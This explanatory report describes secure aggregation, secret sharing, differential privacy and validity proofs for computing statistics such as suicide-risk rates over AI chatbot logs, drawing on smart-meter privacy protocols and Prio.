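# Secure multiparty aggregation for checking statistics over AI chatbot logs

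## Chatbot logs, the people who want statistics from them, and the cryptography involved

Secure multiparty aggregation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties add up numbers without showing them to each other. Cryptographers first worked it out in detail for electricity meters, where a utility needs to know a neighborhood's total consumption but not any one household's. Software makers later adopted it for usage data from phones and browsers. Applying it to AI chatbot logs is a newer idea. Companies hold enormous numbers of these logs. Regulators and researchers would like to know how often conversations turn to suicide, elections or medical advice, and to have some reason to trust the answer, but hardly anyone wants them to read the conversations to get it.

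### What a log contains and who holds it

A conversation log is the stored record of one exchange between a user and a chatbot. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the American civil-liberties organization the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes a log's text from its metadata. The text is whatever the user typed or uploaded and the chatbot's replies. The metadata can include timestamps, the version of the AI system, refusals, policy violations and whether the user asked for a second answer, and sometimes the user's identity, device and location. A log lacks context. Nicholas points out that someone who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding an unpaid sum may be running a scam, or may just dread an awkward talk with an associate.

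*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Respondents also each rated 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their conversations. Consent, anonymization and the removal of identifying details changed how acceptable they found a scenario. The purpose had no detectable effect, nor did whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a technology company. This is a null result from one American sample, but it suggests that users won't find sharing more acceptable merely because the recipient is a regulator.

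The problem the cryptography must solve depends on the log holder, the party that stores the conversations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces who in the supply chain receives usage data, and its cases fall into three arrangements.

With *developer-held* logs, the company that built the model also runs the chatbot and keeps the text, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Such a company can count its own records without cryptography, but everyone else has to trust the result it reports.

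*Deployer-held* logs are kept by a company whose product is built on somebody else's model, and the model's developer sees none of the conversations. For instance, a company might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has made available) and run it on rented servers. The data needed for statistics about the model's use is then spread across firms that may compete with one another. Some cases fall in between. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the text also passes through the servers that host the model. Users and application makers often expect the host not to inspect it, as Stein and colleagues note, though the host might still process it anonymously for safety monitoring.

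With *user-held* logs, no company can read the conversation, because either the model runs on the user's device or a service stores the text under an encryption key that only the user has. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be hard to collect at scale from so many small holders. This arrangement most resembles electricity metering, where many small devices each hold one private record.

### Who wants totals

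Developers want totals to see where their safeguards fail. Regulators and outside researchers mainly want to know how common each harm is. Testers can show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous advice, but only usage records show how often people ask for it. Regulators need that information because an agency with a limited budget has to choose which harms to address.

Nicholas describes how Google stopped Gemini from answering any election questions after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections. Whether the block kept more misinformation than useful information from voters depends on how many people had been asking, which nobody outside Google could find out. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request breakdowns by industry, by region and by purpose, such as therapy or CV screening. If many employers screen applicants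 with the same few AI systems, a biased system can disadvantage the same person in several job applications.

The best-known statistic of this kind came from a chatbot developer, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimates that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives a total of more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This percentage is easy to confuse with the first, which counts users and includes only explicit indicators.

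OpenAI called these numbers its current best estimates, which might "change materially," and explained that for events this rare, a small difference in method can change the result a lot. It compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimates may well be sound, but OpenAI defined the categories and made the measurements itself, and it released no records or labels that outsiders could use to check the count.

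The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires a related count. Starting on July 1, 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online, and they may not contain identifiers or personal information about users. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Their law-firm commentary, *Adam's Law* (2026), discusses a later statute that keeps the definition.

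An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a stricter draft of SB 243, under which operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and would have submitted to regular audits by an independent third party. Late amendments replaced those audits with self-reporting, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support partly for that reason. The change in what operators count also matters, because a referral count measures what the operator did. An operator will report a low number if its detector misses most of the users in danger or if it has few such users. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not define the phrase.

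The duty also affects how companies keep records. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need logs good enough to count referrals accurately, and probably new terms with the vendors who supply their chatbots. The need for new terms follows from the deployer-held arrangement.

Independent audits returned to California law on September 10, 2026, when the governor signed Adam's Law, which adds protections for children who use companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires larger operators to undergo a child-safety audit by 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor checks whether the operator has set up and followed the policies and internal controls that the new chapter requires. The yearly referral count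 is covered in a different chapter, in a section that Adam's Law does not change, so the audit does not require anyone to recompute it.

### What two papers asked for in 2024

Calls for usable statistics predate these laws. In August 2024 Nicholas described a "use case information gap" and suggested several ways to narrow it. Companies could build tools that let users donate their chat histories to researchers. This raises few privacy concerns but yields a skewed sample, since the people with the interest and skill to donate may differ from other users. Companies could also publish transparency reports with summary statistics on high-risk areas such as health care and education. These reports carry little privacy risk, but Nicholas warned that their methods can be opaque and that companies can shape them to serve their own interests. He also asked companies to pilot direct access for researchers,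 perhaps with technical protections such as differential privacy, but acknowledged that these might not reduce the risk enough to justify it. At the time, he found that AI companies offered no information on how people used their products. Anthropic has since opened some Claude usage data to outside researchers.

Multiparty computation entered the discussion the same year. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists many unsolved technical questions, including how secure multiparty computation could let different companies in the AI supply chain analyze user logs together. That wording best fits logs held by deployers. The paper also notes a difficulty specific to deployers: handing over user data may reveal how they use the model inside their products, which can be a trade secret. As inspiration, it cites OpenSAFELY, a medical platform that lets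 researchers analyze patient records in place while obscuring the raw data. The paper does not specify who would hold which numbers in a multiparty computation, what the parties would compute or which kinds of cheating the method should withstand.

A simpler remedy would be to appoint a trusted auditor who reads everything and reports the totals. But the auditor would be one more party that could misuse the information, would know more than any of the others, and would also need an overseer. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Cryptography is attractive here mainly because it can produce the totals without such an auditor.

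### Three deployers and a regulator

Suppose companies A, B and C each offer a companion app built on somebody else's model. Each has labeled the conversations from the past year that show signs of suicidal intent. A regulator wants to know what percentage of all the conversations carry this label. Company B's rate is about twice company A's, and B would rather its competitors and the newspapers didn't know.

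*Secret sharing* splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal it only when combined. Each deployer splits its count into two shares and sends one to each of two aggregation servers, which add up the shares they receive. All sums wrap around at 10,000, as hours on a clock do at 12. Suppose Company A has 180 labeled conversations. It sends server 1 a random number, 7,312, and chooses 2,868 for server 2 because the two add up to 10,180, which wraps around to 180.

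| Deployer | Conversations | With the warning label | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 180 | 7,312 | 2,868 |
| B | 50,000 | 95 | 4,051 | 6,044 |
| C | 750,000 | 925 | 9,406 | 1,519 |
| Total after wrapping | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 769 | 431 |

Server 1 announces 769 and server 2 announces 431, which add up to 1,200. The deployers repeat the procedure with a larger wrap-around point for their conversation counts, which total 1,000,000, and the regulator divides 1,200 by 1,000,000 to get 0.12%. Neither server's share reveals anything about B's 95, because a share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999.

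The wrap-around keeps a single piece from revealing a minimum for the total. In *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, gives the example of an organization that splits spending of £10,000 into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. If all the pieces are positive, whoever receives the £3,000 learns that the spending was at least that much. The ICO notes that its example is simplified and that real systems need further calculations to stop such leaks.

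Secret sharing is the usual building block of *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from their combined data and learn nothing beyond that result. The result need not be a sum; the three deployers could, for example, find out which of them has the highest rate without disclosing any of the rates. Such general computations require many messages between the parties. *Secure aggregation* is the restricted version that handles only sums and counts. It needs far less communication, since each server in the example can do all its adding alone.

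### Whom the parties still have to trust

If the two servers in the example combine their shares, they can recover every deployer's count. The scheme therefore depends on *non-collusion*, the assumption that the aggregation servers do not pool their shares. The regulator might run one server and a university the other. With more servers, a designer can set up the scheme so that more of them would have to collude to recover the counts. The ICO recommends access controls, audit logs and contracts to support this assumption, especially where the parties rely on the same infrastructure, because someone who breaks into it may be able to get the shares without any collusion.

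Cryptographers also classify parties by how they might misbehave. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, like a server that adds correctly but studies every share it receives. A *malicious* party may do anything, like a server that adds 500 to its sum before announcing it. Protocols that withstand malicious parties need extra checks, which take more computing. Even these protocols cannot ensure that inputs are true. Company C can follow every step but enter 25 instead of 925, and nobody will see the discrepancy because the protocol hides C's input.

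An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The three deployers could instead encrypt their counts and send them to a single enclave, which would add them and release only the total. Before sending anything, they would request an *attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program the enclave is running, and check that it matches the adding program they had all inspected. This removes the risk of collusion with a second server, but everyone depends on the chip's maker and on nobody having found a way to read the enclave from outside.

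A *commitment* is a short cryptographic value that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them, so that later tampering can be detected. Company C could publish a commitment to each day's logs that night. If an inspector asks months later for the conversations of March 3, any logs C has altered since that night will no longer match the published value. This check can't detect conversations that C left out before making the commitment.

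### Hidden inputs and revealing results

The table covers only what people can learn while the computation runs. Bluemke and colleagues call protection at this stage *input privacy*, the ability to process information without gaining readable access to it. They distinguish it from *output privacy*, which limits what someone can work out from the published result. They compare input privacy to the envelope around a letter, and output privacy to leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter.

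Multiparty computation protects the inputs, but not what can be inferred from the published total. Once the regulator publishes 1,200, company A can subtract its own 180 and learn that B and C had 1,020 between them. If C had not taken part, A could have found B's exact count by subtracting its own count from the total. Individual users can be exposed in a similar way. If the regulator publishes a new total every hour, and a single conversation in one hour moves it from 1,200 to 1,201, anyone who knows who was chatting then can tell how that conversation was labeled. This can happen even if the servers do everything right. The ICO therefore warns that the method does not protect the output and advises organizations to consider adding differential privacy.

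*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. It requires some randomness in the publication: the regulator might add a random amount, typically about ten either way, and publish 1,193 instead of 1,200. Write $M$ for the randomized procedure that turns a set of records into a published figure. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

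$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

The two sets are interchangeable, so the bound holds in both directions. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the probabilities are nearly equal, so that one record has little effect on which figure is likely to be published. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.11. If an observer knows every other label in the data and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation carries the warning label, the published figure can raise that belief to at most 52.5%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 73%.

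The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a single record, called the *privacy unit*. If the unit is one conversation, the guarantee is weaker for a person who had twenty conversations in the year, because the epsilon that covers their whole history can be up to twenty times the stated one. An epsilon of 0.1 would then become 2, and the factor in the inequality would grow from 1.11 to about 7.4.

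## How smart meters report a total without revealing any household

Electricity metering is the simplest setting for secure aggregation, because each home has one device that produces one number at a time. A smart meter records how much electricity a home uses in each interval, usually 15 or 30 minutes, and automatically sends the readings to an energy company. An older meter shows only a running total, so the company can work out how much a home used between two meter readings but not when.

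### What the readings reveal and what the companies need

Electricity records revealed private information long before smart meters. *SoK*, a 2012 survey of privacy technology for electricity grids by Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, reports that German police in the 1970s found the hideout of the Red Army Faction militant Rolf Heissler by looking for customers who used little electricity and paid in cash. Frequent readings reveal more, including when a household gets up, goes out and goes to bed, which would be useful to a burglar. They can also hint at religion, for instance if a family observes the Sabbath. Large appliances leave recognizable patterns. Researchers could even match a television's power use to the film on the screen from readings taken every two seconds, though half-hourly readings are much too coarse for that.

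Removing customers' names from meter readings is not enough to protect their privacy. Jawurek and colleagues trained a classifier on nameless readings from 53 households over 221 days, and it could tell the households apart by their consumption alone.

Network operators have little use for such detail. National Grid's *Smart Meter Data Privacy Plan* (2024) explains that a supplier needs each customer's consumption to send a bill, while a network operator has different needs. National Grid runs the local cables and substations for 7.8 million British customers. It mainly needs to know how much electricity flows through each part of the network at each moment, so that it can see which transformers are overloaded and where there is room for more heat pumps and electric cars.

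Totals also help detect theft and leaks. If the meter readings on a street add up to much less than the electricity supplied to it, somebody is probably bypassing a meter. With gas or water, the gap may mean a leaking pipe.

### Masks that cancel out

In 2009, privacy and human-rights objections led the Dutch Senate to block a law that would have made smart meters compulsory. Two years later, *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, by Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, proposed four protocols that give a utility the total for a group of homes without the individual readings. Their "low-overhead" protocol is the easiest to follow, and engineers later tested it on real meters.

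The protocol begins with a one-time setup. Every meter $j$ has a private key $X_j$, which never leaves the meter, and a public key $g^{X_j}$, where $g$ is a number that all the meters share. Each meter receives the public keys of all the others in its group. Meter 1 raises meter 2's public key to the power $X_1$, and meter 2 raises meter 1's public key to the power $X_2$. Both get $g^{X_1 X_2}$, which nobody else can feasibly compute from the public keys. This is the standard Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The meters then put the result through a hash function $H$, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a random-looking number, to give each pair its own secret key $K_{j,k}$.

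At each reading time $i$, the two meters in a pair hash their shared key together with $i$. This gives both of them the same fresh random-looking number, without any message passing between them. The meter that comes first in the group's numbering adds the number to its reading, and the other meter subtracts it. The whole mask of meter $j$ is therefore

$$x_{i,j} = \sum_{k \neq j} (-1)^{[k<j]} \, H(K_{j,k} \,\|\, i),$$

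where $[k<j]$ is 1 if meter $k$ comes before meter $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\|$ means that the key and the reading time are joined into one input. The meter adds the mask to its true reading $c_{i,j}$ and reports

$$b_{i,j} = c_{i,j} + x_{i,j} \bmod 2^{32}.$$

A typical reading takes up four bytes, which can hold $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) different values, so the sums wrap around at that number. This keeps each masked report the same length as an ordinary reading. When the utility adds up the reports, each pairwise number is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the sum of the readings.

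For example, three homes might have readings of 4, 7 and 5, with sums that wrap around at 100. Homes 1 and 2 share the number 31, homes 1 and 3 share 58, and homes 2 and 3 share 12.

| Home | Reading | Pairwise numbers | Whole mask | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +31, +58 | 89 | 93 |
| 2 | 7 | −31, +12 | −19 | 88 |
| 3 | 5 | −58, −12 | −70 | 35 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 0 | 216, which wraps to 16 |

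The utility sees 93, 88 and 35, and learns only that the homes used 16 units in total. The homes do not need a second server that they trust not to collude, unlike the three deployers with their two aggregation servers, but they do depend on one another. If homes 1 and 3 give their readings to the utility, it can subtract them from the total and learn that home 2 used 7. In a larger group, the reading of each home that does not collude remains hidden among those of the other homes that do not collude.

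The masks have to change with every reading. If home 1 used the same mask twice and its report rose from 93 to 96, the utility would know that its consumption had gone up by 3. The total is also wrong unless every meter reports. Without home 3, the sum is 181, which wraps to 81, although homes 1 and 2 used only 11. The remaining 70 is the part of their masks that home 3 would have canceled. The pairwise keys are a longer-term weakness, because somebody who has stored the reports and later steals a meter's private key can unmask all of that meter's past readings.

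### Checking the sum against the feeder meter

A dishonest customer can still report using less electricity than they did. An earlier version of the paper by Kursawe and colleagues mentions an FBI report in which spot checks in one American state found that people had tampered with 10% of smart meters. They got the figure through personal communication, so it is only a rough indication. To address fraud, they propose comparing the homes' reported total with the reading from a *feeder meter*, which the utility installs on the cable that supplies the whole group.

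In Kursawe and colleagues' comparison protocol, the utility already has an approximate total and only needs to check whether the homes' readings agree with it. For reading time $i$, all the homes compute the same number $g_i$, and home $j$ sends $g_i^{\,c_{i,j}+x_j}$, where $x_j$ is its reading and $c_{i,j}$ is its mask. The utility multiplies these messages. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, and the masks add up to zero, so the product is $g_i$ raised to the sum of the readings.

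Suppose that, for the same three homes, $g_i$ is 2 and only the remainder after division by 47 counts. Powers of 2 then repeat every 23 steps, so the masks must add up to a multiple of 23, for example 9, 20 and 17. Home 1 sends $2^{4+9}$, which leaves a remainder of 14. The other two send $2^{7+20}$ and $2^{5+17}$, which leave 16 and 24. The product of 14, 16 and 24 leaves 18. If the feeder meter shows 17 units, the utility computes $2^{17}$ and gets 36, which does not match. It tries $2^{16}$ and gets 18, so the homes reported 16 units, one less than the cable delivered. If no total reasonably close to 17 had matched, the utility would have raised an alarm.

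With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 14 to the exponent 13. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the exponent in practice. Because of this, and because $g_i$ changes with every reading, the homes can keep the same masks. Utilities can also use the protocol without a feeder meter, for instance to total the output of solar panels scattered over a region. They then have to try every plausible total, which is feasible because they can usually predict consumption or output fairly well.

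The feeder meter would expose a lie like that of company C, which entered 25 conversations instead of 925. But while it can show that electricity is missing, it can't identify who took it. It also can't detect two neighbors with different tariffs who agree to report some of one's consumption as the other's, because the total stays correct.

The feeder meter can also expose the usage of people who refuse to take part. If home 3 opts out and the other two homes report a total of 11 units, the utility can subtract 11 from the feeder's 16 to get home 3's exact reading. Kursawe and colleagues call this perverse because the customers who care most about privacy end up with less of it than everyone else.

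### Signed readings from certified meters

Most of the calculation can happen outside the meter. The part that measures electricity must be certified, which makes it expensive to change, and it has little spare computing power. Kursawe and colleagues therefore describe a design in which the meter signs a commitment to the raw reading and gives both to the customer. The commitment is $g^{c}h^{r}$, where $c$ is the reading, $r$ is a random number that hides it, and $g$ and $h$ are fixed public numbers.

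The customer's own computer then prepares the masked message and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the utility that the message contains the same reading as the signed commitment, but reveals nothing else about the reading. A customer who enters a lower number cannot produce a valid proof. This ties every report to a certified meter, although it doesn't detect electricity drawn through a wire that bypasses the meter.

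The low-overhead protocol can't support such proofs in practice because it generates its masks with a hash function, which lacks the mathematical structure that makes the proofs efficient. The masking therefore has to happen in trusted meter hardware. Utilities may prefer that anyway for critical monitoring, because they can replace a broken meter but have no authority over a customer's computer.

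### Costs and a test on 100 meters

Kursawe and colleagues compare the resource use of their protocols with that of an earlier one by Garcia and Jacobs. The table below shows how resource use grows with the number of homes, $N$, ignoring constant factors. In the interactive protocol, $p$ of the homes act as leaders, who collect random shares from the other homes and choose their own so that the total is zero.

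| Protocol | Sent by the whole group per reading | Main work for each home per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low-overhead | $N$ four-byte numbers | $N$ hashes |
| Interactive | $N \times p$ numbers | $p$ encryptions |
| Diffie–Hellman | $N^2$ large numbers | $N$ multiplications |
| Pairing-based | $N$ large numbers | $N$ pairings (a slower operation) |
| Garcia and Jacobs | $N^2$ large numbers | $N$ encryptions |

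For 100 homes, the low-overhead protocol sends about 100 numbers instead of about 10,000. All of these protocols also need a setup in which the number of keys sent grows with the square of the number of homes. The low-overhead protocol has to repeat this setup only when the group or its keys change.

In *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, Defend and Kursawe tested the low-overhead protocol on 100 production meters with the meter manufacturer Elster and a Dutch utility. The meters were in a laboratory and communicated over a serial line, with a field trial planned as a next step. In a group of 50, a meter took about 97 milliseconds to mask a reading, and its processor load rose only from 30.02% to 30.11%. Defend and Kursawe calculated that a group could grow to about 300 meters before masking interfered with a meter's other tasks.

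Communication took far longer. With ten groups of ten meters, the central system needed almost five minutes to set up the group keys and about seven minutes to collect six readings from every meter. The system sent all of a group's keys in one message, and the maximum message length limited groups to 27 meters. Utilities that want to use power lines or mobile networks may have much less bandwidth than the laboratory did, in some cases only a few bits per second.

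A later design leaves less of the work to the meters. Danezis, Fournet and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Meter Aggregation via Secret-Sharing*, split each reading between a public storage service and a few independent authorities, much as the three deployers split their counts between two servers. The meters compute only a few hashes and send no extra data. The authorities can also compute functions other than sums, using random data that a third party prepares in advance without handling any readings. Unlike the masking protocol, this design relies on a non-collusion assumption.

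### Six assumptions

The masking and comparison protocols rest on six assumptions about electricity and the companies that sell it, several of which fail for chatbot conversations.

1. Readings are numbers within a known range. A home can draw only so much power, so the utility can choose a wrap-around point that no total will exceed. In the comparison protocol it also has few enough candidates to try them all.

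2. Each home has one certified meter. The meter produces the number and signs it, so a customer cannot easily invent readings or pose as fifty homes.

3. The utility is curious but follows the rules. Kursawe and colleagues let the energy industry decide which meters form a group, on the grounds that companies are unlikely to break their obligations in ways that others can prove. A utility willing to cheat could fill a group with what Defend and Kursawe call "ghost" meters, which do not exist. It would know all of their readings and could subtract them to isolate the one real home. It could also send the meters new software that turns the masking off. A neutral body could register the meters and certify updates, but Defend and Kursawe thought such protections unlikely in reality.

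4. The utility asks only for the sum over a fixed group. If it could get totals for two groups that differ in a single home, subtraction would give that home's reading. Fixed groups are less restrictive than they sound. In a simulation with a million meters in groups of 1,000, Kursawe and colleagues recovered the average consumption of two kinds of household from the group totals alone, by regression on how many of each kind every group contained.

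5. An independent physical measurement of the total exists. The feeder meter does not rely on anything the homes report, and so it can expose false readings that the cryptography would faithfully add up.

6. Harm comes mainly from a series of readings. A single reading of 4 units says very little about anybody. A routine becomes visible only over many hours or days.

The sixth assumption has a drawback for the utility's customers. The utility also receives the totals as a series, one every 15 or 30 minutes, and that series may reveal a household's routine.

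### What an exact total still gives away

In 2015 the Energy Networks Association, a British industry body, concluded that adding together just two meters' readings gave customers enough privacy. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017) doubted this in *Two Is Not Enough*. If one of two neighbors works days and the other nights, they use their appliances at different times, and the sum plainly shows both routines.

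A guessing game measures how much the totals leak about a single home. An attacker receives the complete readings of two homes for one day. A referee secretly picks one of the two, adds its readings to those of other homes, and shows the attacker the total for each interval. The attacker then has to say which of the two homes was included. Pure guessing succeeds half the time. The *advantage* measures how much better the attacker does, on a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for always being right.

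Buescher and colleagues mainly used data from 707 American households and played the game 5,000 times for each setting. Their best attack was a simple one that looked for peaks, meaning readings higher than the ones just before and after, and checked whether the total rose and fell in the same way around them. With 15-minute readings and about 20 homes in the total, the attacker still had an advantage of 50%, which means it picked the right home 75% of the time. The next table converts their other results into percentages of correct guesses.

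| Homes in the total | Correct guesses from a full day | Correct guesses from six hours at night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 91% |
| 5 | 90% | 79% |
| 10 | 82% | 71% |
| 30 | 70% | 62% |
| 50 | 65% | 59% |

The difference between the last two columns supports the sixth assumption, since a longer series gives the attacker more data. Less frequent readings give limited protection. With two homes, the attacker's advantage was still 50% when the meters reported only every four hours. Larger groups protect better, but the advantage falls slowly as homes are added. It was 20% at 92 homes and 10% at 258, where the estimates are less precise.

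Totals could also reveal single appliances. In another version of the game, the attacker had to decide whether a total included a home's full readings or the same readings without one appliance, such as the electric furnace. Buescher and colleagues could detect high-power appliances with a significant advantage in groups of up to 10 homes. The appliances with the highest peak loads tended to be the easiest to find.

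A weakness of the attack is that it assumes a perfect copy of the home's readings for the day, which the protocol hides from the utility. Buescher and colleagues argue that suppliers can make a good guess from past readings, bills and weather data. They also tested an attacker who knew only one home's readings and had to say whether that home was in the total. This attacker did worse but kept a significant advantage in groups of up to 20 homes. The study therefore shows that totals can confirm a suspicion about a household, such as whether anybody was in on a certain day, but not that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown routine from a total of 20 homes. However, the attacks were simple and used a single day of data, while a real utility collects totals all year.

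### What the national roll-outs did instead

No national roll-out appears to have used these protocols. In 2012 Jawurek and colleagues found that smart-grid deployments protected personal data overwhelmingly through rules about consent, access and deletion. Such rules are easy to understand and change, but they protect the data only if everyone who handles it obeys them.

Britain has since had a clear opportunity to do otherwise in its move to half-hourly settlement, which checks whether each supplier bought as much electricity as its customers used in every half hour. Kursawe and colleagues had pointed out that settlement needs only a total for each supplier. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, considered anonymization and a "hidden identity" option in its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2019), though neither is necessarily cryptographic aggregation. It then ruled out both of its "enhanced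 privacy options," according to Wired-Gov's *Decision for access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement*, and decided to let suppliers use the unaggregated readings for forecasting as well. Households can opt out of sharing their half-hourly consumption. By mid-June 2026, more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to the new system, and DESNZ, the British energy ministry, expects the rest to follow by May 2027, according to its *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026).

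Network operators publish totals, but they compute them from household readings they can see. National Grid receives each home's half-hourly readings in unanonymized form and adds them up. It uses totals of at least three meters internally and publishes totals of at least five. National Grid's *Aggregated Smart Meter Data* (2024) states that the industry and the regulator consider five sufficient. In the guessing game, an attacker facing five homes was right 90% of the time, though that attacker had 15-minute readings and a copy of the home's day to compare. National Grid publishes its totals a month late, so a burglar can't use them to find out who is away from home at the time.

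Defend and Kursawe report spending far more time persuading the industry than running tests. Most of the obstacles were not technical. Executives had read about another kind of encryption that needed gigabytes of keys, and they assumed this one did too until the researchers began explaining it with Lego bricks. A harder problem was that many business processes rely on individual readings, and not all of them can switch to totals. Defend and Kursawe thought the most they could realistically expect was a more or less optional feature in the metering standard, which companies could use wherever a total was enough.

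## Adding up conversation labels across servers that do not share data

Secure aggregation came into large-scale use through phones and browsers rather than electricity meters. Phones and browsers are harder to work with because they go offline without warning and their owners can alter the software to send false numbers. Newer protocols cope with both problems, and one service built on them has handled more than 450 million records in a single week.

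In the simplest case, every chatbot conversation already has a label, say 1 if it shows signs of suicidal intent and 0 if it does not. The task is to count the 1s.

### Two servers and two running totals

Firefox's private usage statistics rely on a design from *Prio* (2017), by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh. Each *client*, which is any party that submits a record, whether a phone, a browser or a deployer, splits each value into shares for the servers. The three deployers did the same with their counts, but here every conversation is a separate record. Sums of shares wrap around at a prime larger than the number of records, so the final count never wraps.

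Suppose the prime is 97 and three conversations have the labels 1, 0 and 1. For the first conversation, the client picks 40 at random, sends it to server 1, and sends 58 to server 2, because 40 + 58 is 98, which equals 1 modulo 97.

| Conversation | Label | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 | 58 |
| Second | 0 | 75 | 22 |
| Third | 1 | 13 | 85 |
| Total after wrapping | 2 | 31 | 68 |

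The servers publish 31 and 68, which add up to 99 and wrap to 2.

The servers can still compute a correct total for the remaining records when one is missing, whereas in the masking protocol a single meter that fails to report makes the total wrong. If the third conversation never reaches either server, they publish 18 and 80, which add up to 98 and wrap to 1, the correct count for the other two. Both servers must leave out the same records, though. If only server 2 is missing the third conversation, the sums are 31 and 80, which add up to 111 and wrap to 14, a meaningless result.

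To count several categories at once, the client sends a list with one slot for each. If the categories are medicine, elections, suicide and other, a conversation about an election becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The client splits each slot separately and the servers add the lists slot by slot, which gives four counts. Breaking the counts down by region as well, as Stein and colleagues suggested, requires a slot for each combination, so 20 categories in 50 states take 1,000 slots. The client's work grows with the length of the list. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's tests, an old Samsung Galaxy S III took about a tenth of a second to prepare 100 small numbers and about one second to prepare 1,000.

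Sums can also yield other statistics. If each client submits a conversation's length and the square of that length, the two totals give the average and the variance, since the variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The collector also learns the average, even if it only needs the variance.

### Proving that a hidden label is 0 or 1

With a larger prime, a client in this basic scheme could split 1,000,000 instead of 1, and the shares would look just as random. One altered phone could then add a million to the national count of suicidal conversations. Prio therefore requires a *validity proof*, which shows the servers that a hidden value has the permitted form but reveals nothing else about it.

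For a label $x$, the permitted form is

$$x(x-1) = 0,$$

which only 0 and 1 satisfy. A list of categories must meet this condition in every slot, and its slots must add up to 1. The servers can check the second requirement by adding their shares. Multiplication is harder, because neither server can multiply two hidden numbers by itself. The client does the multiplication for them and has to prove that it did so correctly.

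In a simplified version for one label, the client chooses two straight lines, $f$ and $g$, with random values at 0 and the two numbers to be multiplied at 1, so $f(1) = x$ and $g(1) = x - 1$. The client multiplies the lines to get a quadratic, $h = f \cdot g$, and sends the servers shares of the random values and of $h$'s coefficients. The servers check that $h(1) = 0$. They also pick a random point $r$, other than 1, and check that $h(r) = f(r) \cdot g(r)$. The random values at 0 keep this check from revealing $x$.

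An honest client with the label 1 might start its lines at 5 and 8. Then $f(t) = 5 - 4t$ and $g(t) = 8 - 8t$, and their product is $h(t) = 40 - 72t + 32t^2$. At $t = 1$ this is 0, as required. If the servers pick $r = 3$, the lines give $-7$ and $-16$, whose product is 112, and $h(3)$ is also 112.

Now suppose a client submits 50. The true product at 1 is 50 × 49, or 2,450, which wraps to 25. The servers check that this value is 0, so the client has to send a false quadratic to pass. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so nearly every choice of $r$ reveals that the quadratic is false. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh used a prime about 27 digits long in most of their tests, which gives a false quadratic practically no chance of passing. The servers derive $r$ from a key they keep secret from clients, so that the client cannot predict it.

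These proofs take little computation because they need only simple arithmetic. With five servers in data centers in America and Europe, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy. A system that used an older type of proof, similar to one of the smart-meter protocols by Kursawe and colleagues, was 267 times slower than the system with no privacy. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, a client took 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers, and the servers took less than 2 milliseconds on average to process them. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes to check a submission, however long it is.

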